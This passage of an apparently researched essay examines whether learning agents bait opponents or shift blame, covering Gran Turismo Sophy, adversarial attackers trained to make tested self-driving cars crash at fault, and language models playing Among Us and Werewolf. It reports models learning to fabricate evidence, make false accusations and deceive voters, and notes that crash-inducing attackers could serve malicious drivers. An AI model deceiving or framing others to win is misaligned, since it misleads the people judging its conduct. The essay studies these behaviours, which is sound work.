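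Neither the paper nor its supplement of code and training settings reports that Sophy induced opponents to commit violations. The tactics Wurman and colleagues observed include blocking and disrupting a following car's slipstream. The aggressive blocking before the July event is the conduct most likely to have involved baiting. A driver who swerves in front of a passing car can leave it no time to stop, and under a crude rule, the driver behind would be at fault for the crash. But Sony AI treats the blocking as the agents' misconduct and doesn't suggest that anyone blamed the blocked drivers.

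The absence of reports isn't strong evidence that baiting never happened. The collision counts in the training experiments were meant to capture collisions that the agent might have caused or been penalized for, so they could easily have missed cases where the agent braked early and an opponent ran into it. Counting opponents' errors wouldn't be enough to identify baiting either. In the drone study, a champion human pilot completed every race when flying alone, but on average only 53% of the course in five races against one autonomous drone. Geles and colleagues attribute this to the risks he took to catch up. The drone's speed was enough to explain his errors, and no third party rewarded the drone for them.

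### Later versions

Sony AI (2023) announced Sophy's full release in the commercial game Gran Turismo 7 that November. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025, and PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Power Pack DLC coming December 4* (2025) announced version 3.0. For an exhibition, the developers changed the reward so that human players could adjust how aggressively Sophy drove and overtook, as they explained in GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption*.

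The collision penalties have changed less than the rest of the agent. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists the reward for its baseline Sophy, which still combines a penalty for any contact with one based on an attempt to determine fault. Judging fault may not always be necessary. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes a related agent that sees the track through a simulated camera. It receives a fixed penalty for any contact and another that grows with the difference in speed. As the paper defines them, neither penalty depends on who caused the collision.

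If progress is measured in metres, as it was for Sophy, the fixed penalty equals six metres of progress, or a tenth of a second at 216 km/h. The agent did not drive timidly. Starting last against 19 built-in drivers, it usually finished further ahead than a human champion, although on Sarthe it spent more time in contact with other cars than he did. This fits Sony AI's view that a competent agent can tolerate a small penalty for all contact, at least against the game's own drivers.

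Ma and colleagues tried to automate reward design. A language model wrote reward functions for an agent that should win while "maintaining good sportsmanship", and a model that can interpret video chose the best of the trained agents. In all ten runs with written feedback from a person, the final agent stayed within set limits on contact and on time off the track. When a language model supplied the feedback instead, only three of ten did. The video model's choices matched those of human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time. But the model compared whole agents, which is easier than assigning blame for a single collision. Sony still generally uses human experts to judge the sportsmanship of agents meant for the game.

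Both recent studies measure sportsmanship partly by the total time an agent spends touching other cars. A second of contact counts the same whether the agent rammed an opponent or braked so that the opponent ran into it.

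## Cars trained to cause crashes that are another driver's fault

Sophy gained nothing when an opponent received a penalty, so it had little reason to bait. Researchers who test self-driving software deliberately give agents a reason. They train an agent to drive a simulated car and reward it when a second car, driven by the software under test, crashes and is at fault. The agent does best by creating situations in which the other car's usual driving breaks a rule, which is baiting by set-up. This research is the closest existing evidence on whether learning agents can bait. Papers in the field usually call the learning agent the attacker, whether or not its tactics amount to baiting.

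### Why testers want the tested car to be at fault

Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in every million hours of driving, according to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). To show that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, then start again whenever it changed the planning software. Testers therefore use simulators, and to save time they train some of the simulated road users to create dangerous situations.

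An attacker that earns reward for any crash rams the tested car. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two attackers against a driver that followed hand-written rules. When the attackers earned reward only for the driver's failure, the driver failed in all 1,000 test episodes, and each attacker crashed in about 98% of them. An engineer can't use such crashes to improve the driver, because any driver would have failed.

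Wachi therefore also gave each attacker a personal reward for keeping to its route and arriving quickly, which a crash would reduce. The driver still failed in 84.5% of episodes, while each attacker failed in fewer than 4%. In one example, an attacker got the driver to hit a rock without hitting anything itself. Some of the driver's failures may not have been crashes, since the attackers also succeeded if the driver arrived very late. The personal reward discouraged ramming, but no rule determined who was to blame for a crash.

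Wachi's comparisons also show that this tactic is hard to learn, even with direct reward. When the attackers learned from the two rewards alone, the driver failed in 6.9% of episodes, against 5.2% when the other cars had learned only to drive well, a difference that could be due to chance. Spreading the reward for a failure over the moments when an attacker was near the driver raised the rate to 57%. Re-running failed episodes with only some of the attackers, to find which ones had caused the failure, raised it to 69%. The rest of the improvement came from storing failures separately so that training could return to them often. These aids address the problems of credit assignment and exploration that make a shove in football hard to learn. An agent trained only to win a game would not usually have all of them.

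In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) added a fault rule to the reward. In their simulation, a car approaches a crossing while a learning algorithm controls a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. When any collision counted as a success, the car was blameless in most of the collisions the algorithm found. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. Corso and colleagues then counted a collision only if the car had responded improperly to danger for more than a set share of the time. After this change, the car drove improperly at some point before every collision, and in most cases for over a quarter of the episode.

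In one of the new collisions, the car didn't stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. Corso and colleagues say the car was clearly to blame, but it failed to stop because of sensor errors that the algorithm had chosen. This result is useful to a tester who wants to know how the car copes with bad sensors. It is a poor guide to who wronged whom, because the fault rule was based only on how the car drove, not on what the algorithm had done to its sensors.

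Accounting for fault in the reward is still not standard practice. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the general approach as a reward for colliding with the car being tested, plus terms that keep the scenario reasonable.

### A fault rule that a computer can check

Corso and colleagues took their fault rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues devised at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. RSS translates a legal idea, the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, into conditions on speed and distance. It formalises five rules:

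1. Don't hit another car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way unless others give it to you.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can prevent an accident without causing another, do so.

For the first rule, RSS defines a safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

gap = rt + at²/2 + (r + at)²/2b − f²/2B

Here r and f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to a during that time, and must then brake at b or harder. B is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers.

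As an illustration, suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is one second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe gap is 56.5 metres. When the gap is smaller than that, the rear car has to brake. If a crash follows because one of the cars didn't respond as the rules require, that car is responsible under RSS.

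A driver who brakes sharply for no reason can exploit this rule. If the car behind has been following at 40 metres and runs into the braking car, the follower is to blame under RSS, because the formula doesn't include the front car's reason for braking. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower that keeps its distance and brakes as required will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. A baiter therefore has to find a target that doesn't follow the rule, and a tester looks for the same kind of target.

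A higher B requires longer gaps, so more drivers on a real road are in breach and a baiter has more targets. If B were infinite, every driver would have to treat the car ahead as if it were standing still. The gap in the example would grow to 81.5 metres, and traffic couldn't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another.

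### Rewarding an attacker for the other car's fault

In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) used RSS to reward an attacker on a simulated three-lane highway. They were inspired by Gleave and colleagues (2019), who trained simulated humanoid robots to beat opponents in zero-sum games. Those robots won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. This showed that a learning agent can make a competent opponent fail without attacking it directly, though it wasn't baiting, because no referee assigned blame.

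The tested car was itself a reinforcement learning agent. Its reward encouraged it to keep a safe distance, stay in the centre of a lane and hold a desired speed, and it received −2 for any collision, whoever was at fault. It chose one of 12 combinations of speed change and lane change once a second. The attacker observed the surrounding cars and the tested car's action, and earned reward if the tested car was at fault in a collision with any car, including the attacker.

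The reward covers four of the five RSS rules, because limited visibility doesn't arise on this highway. To decide fault, the program looks at where the two cars were one step before the crash. It then checks whether the car at fault was trying to avoid the crash, either by braking hard or by abandoning a lane change:

| Position one step before the crash | Car at fault | Attacker's reward if the tested car is at fault | Attacker's reward if the other car is at fault |
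|---|---|---|---|
| Neither car is on a lane marking | The rear car | +1, or +0.5 if it tried to avoid the crash | −1, or −0.5 if it tried |
| One car is changing lanes and hits a car in its new lane | The car changing lanes | +1, or +0.5 if it tried | −1, or −0.5 if it tried |
| The cars are on different lane markings | Mainly the car on the left | +0.8, or +0.3 if it tried | −0.8, or −0.3 if it tried |

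The attacker gets the highest reward when the tested car makes no attempt to avoid the crash, because Zhang and colleagues consider such failures the most harmful. Since the program has access to every car's true position, the attacker can't gain reward by feigning harm or making false accusations. Most of the reward it can get comes from real violations by the tested car.

But the fault rule covers only the last second before the crash. If the attacker cuts in dangerously, brakes and gets hit a second later, the crash is judged as an ordinary rear-end collision. The complete version of RSS traces a collision back to the moment when the situation first became dangerous. Zhang and colleagues left that part out, but they suggest adding it in future work, with an attacker that has a memory.

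The attacker trained for 100,000 episodes. Zhang and colleagues then ran a million episodes with the attacker and a million without it, each lasting up to 200 seconds with 10 other cars on the road. They gave each crash a code, with codes 2 to 7 meaning that the tested car was at fault. These at-fault crashes rose from 51 without the attacker to 1,172 with it, a 23-fold increase, though fewer than one in 850 episodes with the attacker ended in one. With 15 other cars the number rose from 69 to 755, and with 20 it rose from 45 to 677.

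The increase of 1,121 crashes per million episodes is a rough induced violation rate, because it compares a highway with an attacker to one without, rather than a suspicious manoeuvre to a neutral one. Any extra car that started each episode near the tested car might have caused some of the increase, however it drove.

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an attacker could make the tested car crash without hitting it directly, but 1,076 of the 1,172 crashes were between the attacker and the tested car. In the largest group, 504 crashes, the tested car moved from the left lane into the middle lane and collided with the attacker, which was entering the middle lane from the right. This kind of crash never occurred without the attacker.

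The attacker had access to the tested car's action, so it may have learned to enter the gap that the tested car was moving into. Zhang and colleagues consider both cars at fault in this situation, but hold the tested car mainly responsible because Chinese traffic law requires the car on the left to yield. So the attacker was partly to blame in 43% of its successes, even under the rule used to reward it. In a country without that law, it might have received all or none of the blame.

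Another 657 crashes have code 1, which the paper describes inconsistently. Its definitions use code 1 for crashes that were the other car's fault and that the other car tried to avoid, but its results section counts codes 1 to 7 as the tested car's fault. If the definitions are right, the other car was to blame for at least 36% of the crashes with the attacker present. All but one of the 657 crashes involved the attacker itself. The share could be higher because the results omit code 0, which covers crashes that were the other car's fault and that it didn't try to avoid.

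The reward may explain why so many crashes were the attacker's own fault. The attacker received −1 if the tested car drove away, but at most a 0.5 penalty if it caused a crash itself. It also lost 0.05 with every step. When the tested car was unlikely to be blamed for a crash, the attacker could therefore get a smaller penalty by causing one than by letting the car drive away.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of their success to the tested car's own reward. In one episode, the car had to choose between hitting the car in front and being hit from behind. Being hit from behind would have been someone else's fault, but both crashes carried the same 2-point penalty, so the car had no reason to prefer it and ran into the car in front. Penalizing all contact equally gives an agent nothing to gain by shifting blame, but it also seems to make the agent easier to bait, because the agent never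 learns to treat crashes it would be blamed for as worse than others.

### Penalising conspicuous driving

In *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021) let up to three attackers work together. Their framework, STARS, gives the attackers +10 if the tested car collides with anything on the road, and −10.5 if an attacker accelerates or brakes beyond a threshold or changes lanes. It doesn't determine which car broke a rule. A small extra reward based on distance speeds up training.

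Because the penalty is larger than the reward, an attacker that changes lanes once to cause a crash ends up with −0.5. It can gain only by causing the crash while driving smoothly in its own lane. The formula measures how conspicuous the attacker's driving is, although Liu and colleagues describe it as assigning responsibility according to human common sense. It penalizes a safe, properly signalled lane change as much as a reckless one. If a background car runs into the tested car from behind, the attackers still get their 10 points, although the tested car did nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues call it obvious that the tested car was to blame in their example crashes, but they report no independent judgments.

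On a four-lane highway, the attackers caused crashes in the following percentages of episodes:

| Driving method under test | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 47.88% | 76.08% | 72.75% |
| Robust value iteration | 47.06% | 74.55% | 85.49% |
| D3QN | 13.64% | 27.75% | 58.24% |
| PPO | 1.86% | 2.32% | 3.67% |

Value iteration plans its route using a simplified model of the road with a limited number of states. Its robust version is meant to be safer. D3QN and PPO are reinforcement learning methods. Adding a second attacker raised value iteration's crash rate from 47.88% to 76.08%, but raised PPO's only from 1.86% to 2.32%. The choice of target made far more difference than the number of attackers, and it also mattered in the payoff model.

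Value iteration crashed so often partly because it drove badly. Liu and colleagues note that many of its lane changes were risky, so an attacker only had to drive beside it. A car that changes lanes without enough room would sometimes hit ordinary traffic too, and the results don't include crash rates without attackers, so they don't show how many of these crashes the attackers caused.

The tactics against D3QN look more like baiting. In one, which Liu and colleagues call a siege, one attacker drives in front of the tested car and another beside it. The tested car tries to overtake through the space between them and crashes. In another tactic, two attackers occupy the neighbouring lane while the tested car follows another car, which it hits after failing to slow down. The same trained attackers used both tactics, depending on where the cars started.

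On a road with a merging lane, one attacker kept a suitable distance in front of the tested car while a second attacker timed its merge. The tested car changed lanes in response and hit a car slightly behind it in the next lane. An adjudicator who examined either attacker alone would see ordinary driving. The set-up can be detected only by comparing the two attackers' positions, so a rule about individual acceleration and lane changes can't catch it.

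These tactics suggest that, when nothing else changes, a penalty for obvious provocation works as it does in the payoff model, where it lowers the payoff for conspicuous acts but not for inconspicuous ones. The attackers in STARS still had a reason to make the tested car crash, and against three of the four methods they often did so within the limits.

### Asking whether a careful driver would have crashed

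In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe CARS, a system that selects a car near the tested one and steers it towards a collision. CARS then replays each collision to assess responsibility. In the replay, the attacking car repeats exactly what it did, while a model of a careful and competent driver controls the tested car's speed. If this driver avoids the collision, CARS attributes the original one to the tested software.

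The idea of a careful and competent driver comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as driving well in critical situations. It warns that if a model of this driver is too careful, self-driving cars would become so conservative that they are less useful, and that a less skilled model would set a poor standard.

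Xiao and colleagues mainly use the Fuzzy Safety Model. According to *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025), the model was originally meant to distinguish cut-in crashes that the driver behind could prevent from those they couldn't. The model brakes gently when stopping might become difficult, and harder as a collision becomes more likely. In CARS it takes 0.75 seconds to react, brakes by at most 6 metres per second squared and never steers.

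CARS produced 408 collisions in simulations based on nuScenes, a set of traffic recordings from Boston and Singapore. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided 88.7% of them, a Japanese careful-driver model avoided 79.7%, and a model that followed RSS avoided 97.1%. All three models avoided the same 73.8% of the collisions, and only 2.2% were avoided by none of them. The models can only brake, so a driver who could also steer might have avoided more.

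Three earlier methods for generating crashes did worse. The Fuzzy Safety Model could have avoided 7.3% of the collisions from STRIVE, 21.1% from Bezier-CAT and 44.8% from SafeSim. The SafeSim figure is uncertain because it is based on only 29 collisions, of which the model could have avoided 13.

Xiao and colleagues say they optimise the attacker for collisions they can attribute to the tested software, but the reward they publish has no term for fault. It gives the attacker points for getting closer to the tested car and for hitting it, and penalises it for taking too long. They run the check with the careful driver afterwards.

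The attacker's driving style probably explains the high percentage better than the reward does. The attacker had learned to imitate ordinary traffic before this training. Its peak acceleration in the collisions averaged 2.3 metres per second squared, compared with nearly 29 for Bezier-CAT. An attacker that approaches gradually leaves a careful driver time to brake. Xiao and colleagues also trained a version that could represent fewer kinds of movement. It accelerated more sharply, and the share of its collisions that the Fuzzy Safety Model could avoid fell to 45.2%.

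The attacker may have caused a collision that the tested car could have avoided. The examples include an attacker that drifts across the lane boundary and one that hits the tested car almost at right angles. A traffic court might well blame the driver who drifted, even if the other driver could have braked in time. CARS measures only whether the tested car fell short of a standard, not how the attacker drove. An unknown share of the 88.7% would therefore be the attacker's fault under ordinary traffic rules, and a police officer would have no reason to side with the attacker in those cases.

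The replay also favours the attacker by keeping its path fixed. The careful driver only has to avoid a car heading for where the tested car was. An attacker that could react might have hit the careful driver too.

CARS worked against planners that its attacker hadn't trained with. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the tested planner with a simpler version, the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided 87.8% of the resulting collisions. With CTG, a planner of a different design, it avoided 86.0%. These percentages are shares of the collisions that occurred, so they don't measure how often the attacker succeeded. The published counts imply about 180 collisions with the simpler planner and 315 with CTG, compared with 408 with the original. If all three planners drove in the same scenes, the attacker succeeded less often against the two it hadn't trained with.

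Without further training, the attacker also caused avoidable collisions on Chinese motorways and at a German roundabout, with shares of 76.4% and 57.5% respectively. The roundabout figure may be lower as much because of the judge as because of the attacker, since a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a crash on a curve with cars approaching from the side.

### When the judges disagree

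The three driver models gave different verdicts on about 98 of the 408 collisions, or 24%. All three were applied to identical driving, so the verdict depended only on how quickly and how hard each model assumes a good driver would brake. The tested car was excused in about 83 collisions under the Japanese model and in only 12 under RSS. Xiao and colleagues treat the cases with differing verdicts as informative because they mark the limit of what can reasonably be expected of a driver.

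An attacker trained to bait could exploit disagreements between the judges. If its reward depended on one model's verdicts, training would make it repeat any kind of collision that model judged to be the tested car's fault, including collisions that the other two would excuse. In CARS, the judges disagreed roughly a quarter of the time even though the attacker's reward ignored fault. Rewarding the attacker for verdicts would probably increase the disagreement. Sony AI had similar trouble with its hand-written rules for racing.

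Requiring all three models to agree would make this harder. It would reduce the attributed share of these collisions from 88.7% to 73.8%, and an attacker would have to find situations where all three were wrong. But the three share weaknesses, since none can steer and none considers what the attacker did or why.

They may also apply a standard that human drivers don't meet. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* notes that drivers temporarily accept smaller safety margins after a lane change, so they may brake differently from the Fuzzy Safety Model. An attacker that cuts in and then brakes could exploit that habit, and the model might classify the driver as at fault for something most people do.

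Studies also sometimes use these models for traffic that regulators did not intend them to cover. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes Regulation 157 as a standard for motorway driving below 60 km/h without lane changes. CARS uses a model based on that regulation for city streets and a roundabout, where regulators might prefer a different model.

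To detect baiting, an adjudicator would need a second replay. The replay in CARS changes how the target responds and keeps the attacker's conduct fixed, so it shows whether the target should have done better. Measuring the induced violation rate requires a replay that keeps the target the same and replaces the attacker's manoeuvre with a neutral one. Wachi did something similar by re-running failures with some of the attackers removed. If a careful driver avoids the crash, and the tested car also avoids it when the attacker drives normally, the tested car made a mistake and the attacker induced it. Both replays are easy to run in a simulator, but no court or race steward can run them exactly.

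### Direct reward, fixed targets and testing

All of these attackers received direct rewards, even when a fault rule affected the reward, as in Zhang and colleagues' work. The results show that agents can learn to set up other drivers, though sometimes only with extra help, but they don't show how often an agent would learn to do so unprompted. Wachi's comparison cars, which learned only to drive well, don't test that either, because they got no reward when the tested driver failed.

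The targets also didn't learn while the attackers trained, so an attacker could keep exploiting any weakness it found. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the crashes to retrain the tested car, or training both cars together as opponents. The tests with other planners in CARS don't show how an attacker would fare against a target that learns, because those planners, though new to the attacker, didn't learn from it either.

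The testers mean no harm, and they look for crashes that the tested car should have avoided partly because engineers can fix those. But the same attackers would work equally well for someone who wanted to cause crashes. *D4+* (2025), which searches for manoeuvres that make self-driving cars fail, warns that if an aggressive driver discovered one, malicious drivers around the world could copy it. A manoeuvre that works on one car may work on every car with the same software, so until the manufacturer released an update, a baiter would face a nearly fixed target, much like the one in these experiments.

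## Language models in Among Us and Werewolf, where players vote on guilt

In hidden-role games such as Among Us and Werewolf, the judges are the other players, and most of them have seen very little, unlike the programs that judge simulated crashes, which know where every car was. A few players secretly form a hostile team and know who their teammates are, while the rest know only their own role. The hostile players kill the others one by one, and between killings everyone still alive discusses who is responsible and votes to eject somebody. The other players win by ejecting the hostile team, which wins if it survives until it is no longer outnumbered.

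The voters act as judges, and each decides guilt by whatever makes a player look hostile to them. A wrong verdict helps the minority (the impostors or werewolves) by removing an opponent and leaving the real culprit in the game. An agent rewarded only for winning has an outcome reward.

The main charge in these games is belonging to the hostile team, so a hostile player who accuses an innocent player of this is making a false accusation. Baiting would mean getting the innocent player to do something that counts against him with the voters. The clearest case would be a real mistake, such as using a special power to kill a teammate. A protest that only sounds guilty would be a weaker case.

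### Training crewmates to find the impostor

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a text version of Among Us on a small grid of rooms. One impostor and four crewmates move between the rooms, and each player sees only what happens in their own room. Crewmates have tasks to complete and see nothing while working on one. The impostor can kill a crewmate in the same room but must then wait before killing again. When a crewmate reports a body, each player speaks twice, using at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each time. Then they vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game.

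The crewmates receive +1 if they finish every task or eject the impostor, and −1 if only one of them is left with the impostor. Ejecting an innocent crewmate therefore helps the impostor as much as killing one, without the wait or the risk of a witness.

The players run on RWKV, a language model that uses the same amount of computation per token however long the text gets. This is useful because a single player's record of a game often reaches tens of thousands of tokens. Most of the experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter version, which is small by current standards. Before training, it often voted to eject the wrong player.

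Standard reinforcement learning, with rewards for winning and for completing tasks, taught the crewmates little about whom to suspect. A crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly and win because the others were right. Even when Sarkar and colleagues started this training with a model that could already pick out the impostor, the model soon voted for everyone with equal probability.

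They therefore added two training signals. Before the discussion and between messages, the game prompts each living crewmate to say whom it would vote for. The first signal trains the model to give the real impostor a higher probability. The second rewards a speaker for how much its message raised that probability, summed over the living crewmates. Suppose three crewmates give the impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a message raises these to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The sum rises from 0.9 to 1.6, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.7 before weighting.

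On a grid of four rooms, the untrained model and a larger untrained version with seven billion parameters each won less than 20% of games. Crewmates trained with both signals won twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as the larger untrained model. Most of the improvement over standard training came from learning to predict the impostor. Rewarding persuasive messages added relatively little, because crewmates that had learned to judge others already shared their suspicions.

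The trained crewmates often made up evidence against the real impostor. They were rewarded only for moving the others towards the right answer, so they could earn the reward even when their reasons were false. Merely naming a player generally made the others more likely to vote against that player. When voters are so easily swayed, a false accusation is an easy alternative to baiting, because it works without any response from the target.

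### What the impostors learned

Those crewmates had faced an impostor that didn't adapt. Sarkar and colleagues next trained both sides in turns, each against earlier versions of the other. The impostor received the game's reward for its side and a reversed message reward, which it earned by lowering the probability that crewmates assigned to the real impostor. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the training run.

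The adapted impostors imitated the way crewmates talked and answered accusations by accusing another crewmate. Crewmates who hadn't seen the killing tended to support what others claimed, so the tactic sometimes worked. Sarkar and colleagues base this on reading the discussions and don't report how often it happened.

The reversed message reward encouraged the impostor to mislead the voters, which is close to rewarding the verdict itself, so the counter-accusations aren't a clear case of a tactic arising from outcome reward. But impostors without this training also made counter-accusations when they faced strong crewmates, though less often. Sarkar and colleagues think the model was copying the accusations it had just read.

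The message reward would have been little help in learning to bait, because it goes to the player who has just spoken and covers only the change in belief since the previous survey. If an impostor insulted Orange, and Orange's angry reply made the others suspicious, Orange would lose reward for replying. The impostor would be rewarded only through the game's final result, a signal that had proved too weak to keep crewmates voting sensibly.

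One game in the paper's appendix ends with a wrongful ejection. Pink, the impostor, is left with only Orange and Purple. Orange begins with a muddled claim to have been playing as Pink. Pink accuses Orange, Purple accuses Pink, and Orange then accuses Purple. Purple speaks last and accuses Pink again, but Orange receives two votes to Pink's one, and Pink wins.

Pink's accusation was false, but Orange then made a real mistake by accusing Purple, an innocent teammate, who apparently voted against Orange despite having named Pink twice. This is weak evidence that Pink goaded Orange into lashing out, because Orange was already incoherent before Pink spoke, and crewmates in other games in the appendix make similarly confused statements. A better test would replay the discussion many times with a neutral remark in place of Pink's accusation and count how often Orange still accused Purple.

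In some early training runs, the crewmates developed something like a set-up. When all of them learned together, they sometimes stopped talking, so only the impostor spoke and the others voted it out. In other runs, everybody waited in the starting room and ejected whoever left. The crewmates were treating ordinary behaviour as proof of guilt, and at first they won nearly every game this way. This wasn't baiting, because the player they ejected really was the impostor, but a newcomer who spoke up would have looked just as guilty. Sarkar and colleagues prevented these conventions by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that it didn't learn to follow them.

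### Movement as well as talk

An impostor in Among Us could also frame someone without speaking, for example by leading a crewmate to a body and leaving before others arrive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) argues that earlier testbeds can't test non-verbal deception. The earlier Among Us studies it cites include one by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025). *Lies We Can See* introduces MineAmongUs, a three-dimensional version built in Minecraft, where agents see the game as images, move around, attack one another and talk in meetings. Agents there would have more ways to arrange an incriminating scene.

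The contrast with earlier work is only partial. In Sarkar and colleagues' grid, players could see others leaving a room, and crewmates used these sightings as evidence that someone had fled from a body. An impostor could in principle have exploited this by getting an innocent player to leave the room while others were watching.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between language model agents, with more than a million tokens of discussion. All the agents mainly told others what to do, but impostors offered slightly more explanations and denials. Impostors deceived mostly through evasive wording rather than outright lies, and they did so more under social pressure, though it rarely improved their chances of winning. Like Sophy's predecessors, impostors that explain themselves are avoiding blame rather than shifting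 it to someone else.

### Why wolves might attack their own side

In Werewolf, the hostile team has another way to look innocent. The wolves choose a victim each night, and some villagers have special powers. The Seer can check whether one player is a wolf. Some versions, such as the one in *WereWolf-Plus* (2025), also have a Witch, who learns whom the wolves attacked and can save that player with a single-use healing potion. She also has one dose of poison, which she can use to kill a player she suspects.

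If the wolves attack one of their own and the Witch saves him, she will probably think he is a villager. This is feigned harm, because he poses as the victim of his own team's attack. The wolves have induced the Witch to waste her potion, but this is baiting only if someone then holds that mistake against her.

Suppose, using made-up values, that a dead villager is worth 1 to the wolves, a dead wolf is worth −2, and having the Witch trust a wolf is worth 1. If she uses her potion, nobody dies and the potion is gone whether the victim was a wolf or a villager, so a self-attack is better than an ordinary attack by 1, the value of her trust. If she doesn't use it, the self-attack is worse by 3, because the wolves lose a teammate and fail to kill a villager. The self-attack is therefore better on average only if she saves the victim more than three times in four.

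Posing as a victim also works only if somebody draws the wrong conclusion. *Optimal Strategy in the Werewolf Game*, a theoretical study from 2024, proves that in a version of the game without a Seer, wolves always do worse by killing one of their own. The wolves in that proof return to their usual strategy afterwards and apparently gain no trust, so the self-attack only reduces their number.

Experienced human players know the tactic. For *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), Ye, Zhang and colleagues collected 331 games from 17 expert players, who wrote down the reasons for their decisions. In one game, a player claiming to be the Witch says she didn't save the first victim because he might have been a wolf attacked by his own side to use up her potion. He was the Hunter, another villager with a special power, and she was a wolf. Her excuse could persuade the others only if they knew that wolves sometimes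 attack their own. In another game, the Seer argues that wolves would never have killed one of their own, so a player's death proves that the two of them weren't wolves together.

### Did trained wolves learn it?

In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play a version of Werewolf with two wolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary villagers. The rules forbid wolves to kill themselves or each other, so self-attacks could not occur.

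Even without this rule, attacking itself would have been a poor tactic for a wolf. The Doctor chooses whom to protect without knowing whom the wolves have attacked, and after training it protected itself on the first night with probability 0.94. If it spread the remaining probability evenly over the other six players, it would save a self-attacking wolf only one time in a hundred. The morning announcement doesn't name a player who was saved, so only the Doctor would have reason to trust the wolf.

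The agents did learn to choose among other tactics. A language model proposed three possible actions, and a small network trained by reinforcement learning picked one. An agent gained 100 points for winning and lost 100 for losing. Wolves also gained 5 points when the village voted out an innocent player. When the other six players were copies of the trained agent, a seventh copy won 70% of its games as a wolf, compared with 61% for an agent without the trained network. When the other players were people, the win rates were 67% and 54%.

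The paper describes two tactics similar to the ones at issue. In one example, a wolf speaks last before the vote, claims to be the Seer and falsely accuses an innocent player of being a wolf. In another, a wolf votes against a teammate whom the Seer has exposed, because defending him would look suspicious. Like a self-attack, this harms the wolf's own side to make one wolf look innocent, but the teammate was probably lost anyway. The paper doesn't report how often either tactic occurs.

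Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, retrained the language model itself, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for a game with the same roles. The model produced many statements for each role, and the researchers grouped similar statements into strategies. An algorithm then played the game with these strategies and tracked how much better or worse each would have done than the current mix of strategies. The researchers trained the model to prefer statements from the more successful strategies, then repeated the process with the new model.

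At first, most wolves kept quiet about their role or posed as villagers, some posed as the Seer or Doctor, and a few gave themselves away by accident. In later rounds, the accidental confessions disappeared and two new groups of statements appeared, one with invented Seer results and the other defending a teammate while directing suspicion at scapegoats. This is the clearest evidence in the Werewolf studies that training on the game's payoffs changed how wolves assign blame, by teaching them to make false accusations. The groups cover only statements made in discussion, so they couldn't show whether wolves attacked themselves at night.

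The game used by Ye and colleagues has a Witch, so a self-attack could win her trust. They first trained versions of the Qwen2.5 model on the experts' games and on written strategy advice. They then had these versions play against various other models, labelled their individual decisions as good or bad, and trained them to make more of the good ones. A Witch's first-night decision was labelled good if she saved someone and bad if she didn't. Further training along these lines made her save the first victim more often, which is the condition that makes self-attack worthwhile by the calculation above.

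But the labels gave the wolves no particular reason to attack themselves. They favoured attacks on villagers with special powers from the second day on, and marked a failure to attack anyone as bad. The four measures that Ye and colleagues report for games as wolves don't include self-attack, so they don't show whether the wolves ever exploited the trusting Witch. An earlier study with prompted models, *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023), allowed self-attack, since its list of possible victims included the wolves. Both wolves chose somebody else on the night it prints, but one night isn't enough to show how often self-attack occurred.

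### Mistakes that wolves can use

Ye and colleagues measured something closer to baiting. They ran 50 games in which their trained model played the wolves and GPT-4o played the villagers, and recorded the villagers' mistakes. Against this model, GPT-4o's Witch poisoned fellow villagers more often, and its Guard protected wolves more often, than against a version trained only on the experts' games and advice.

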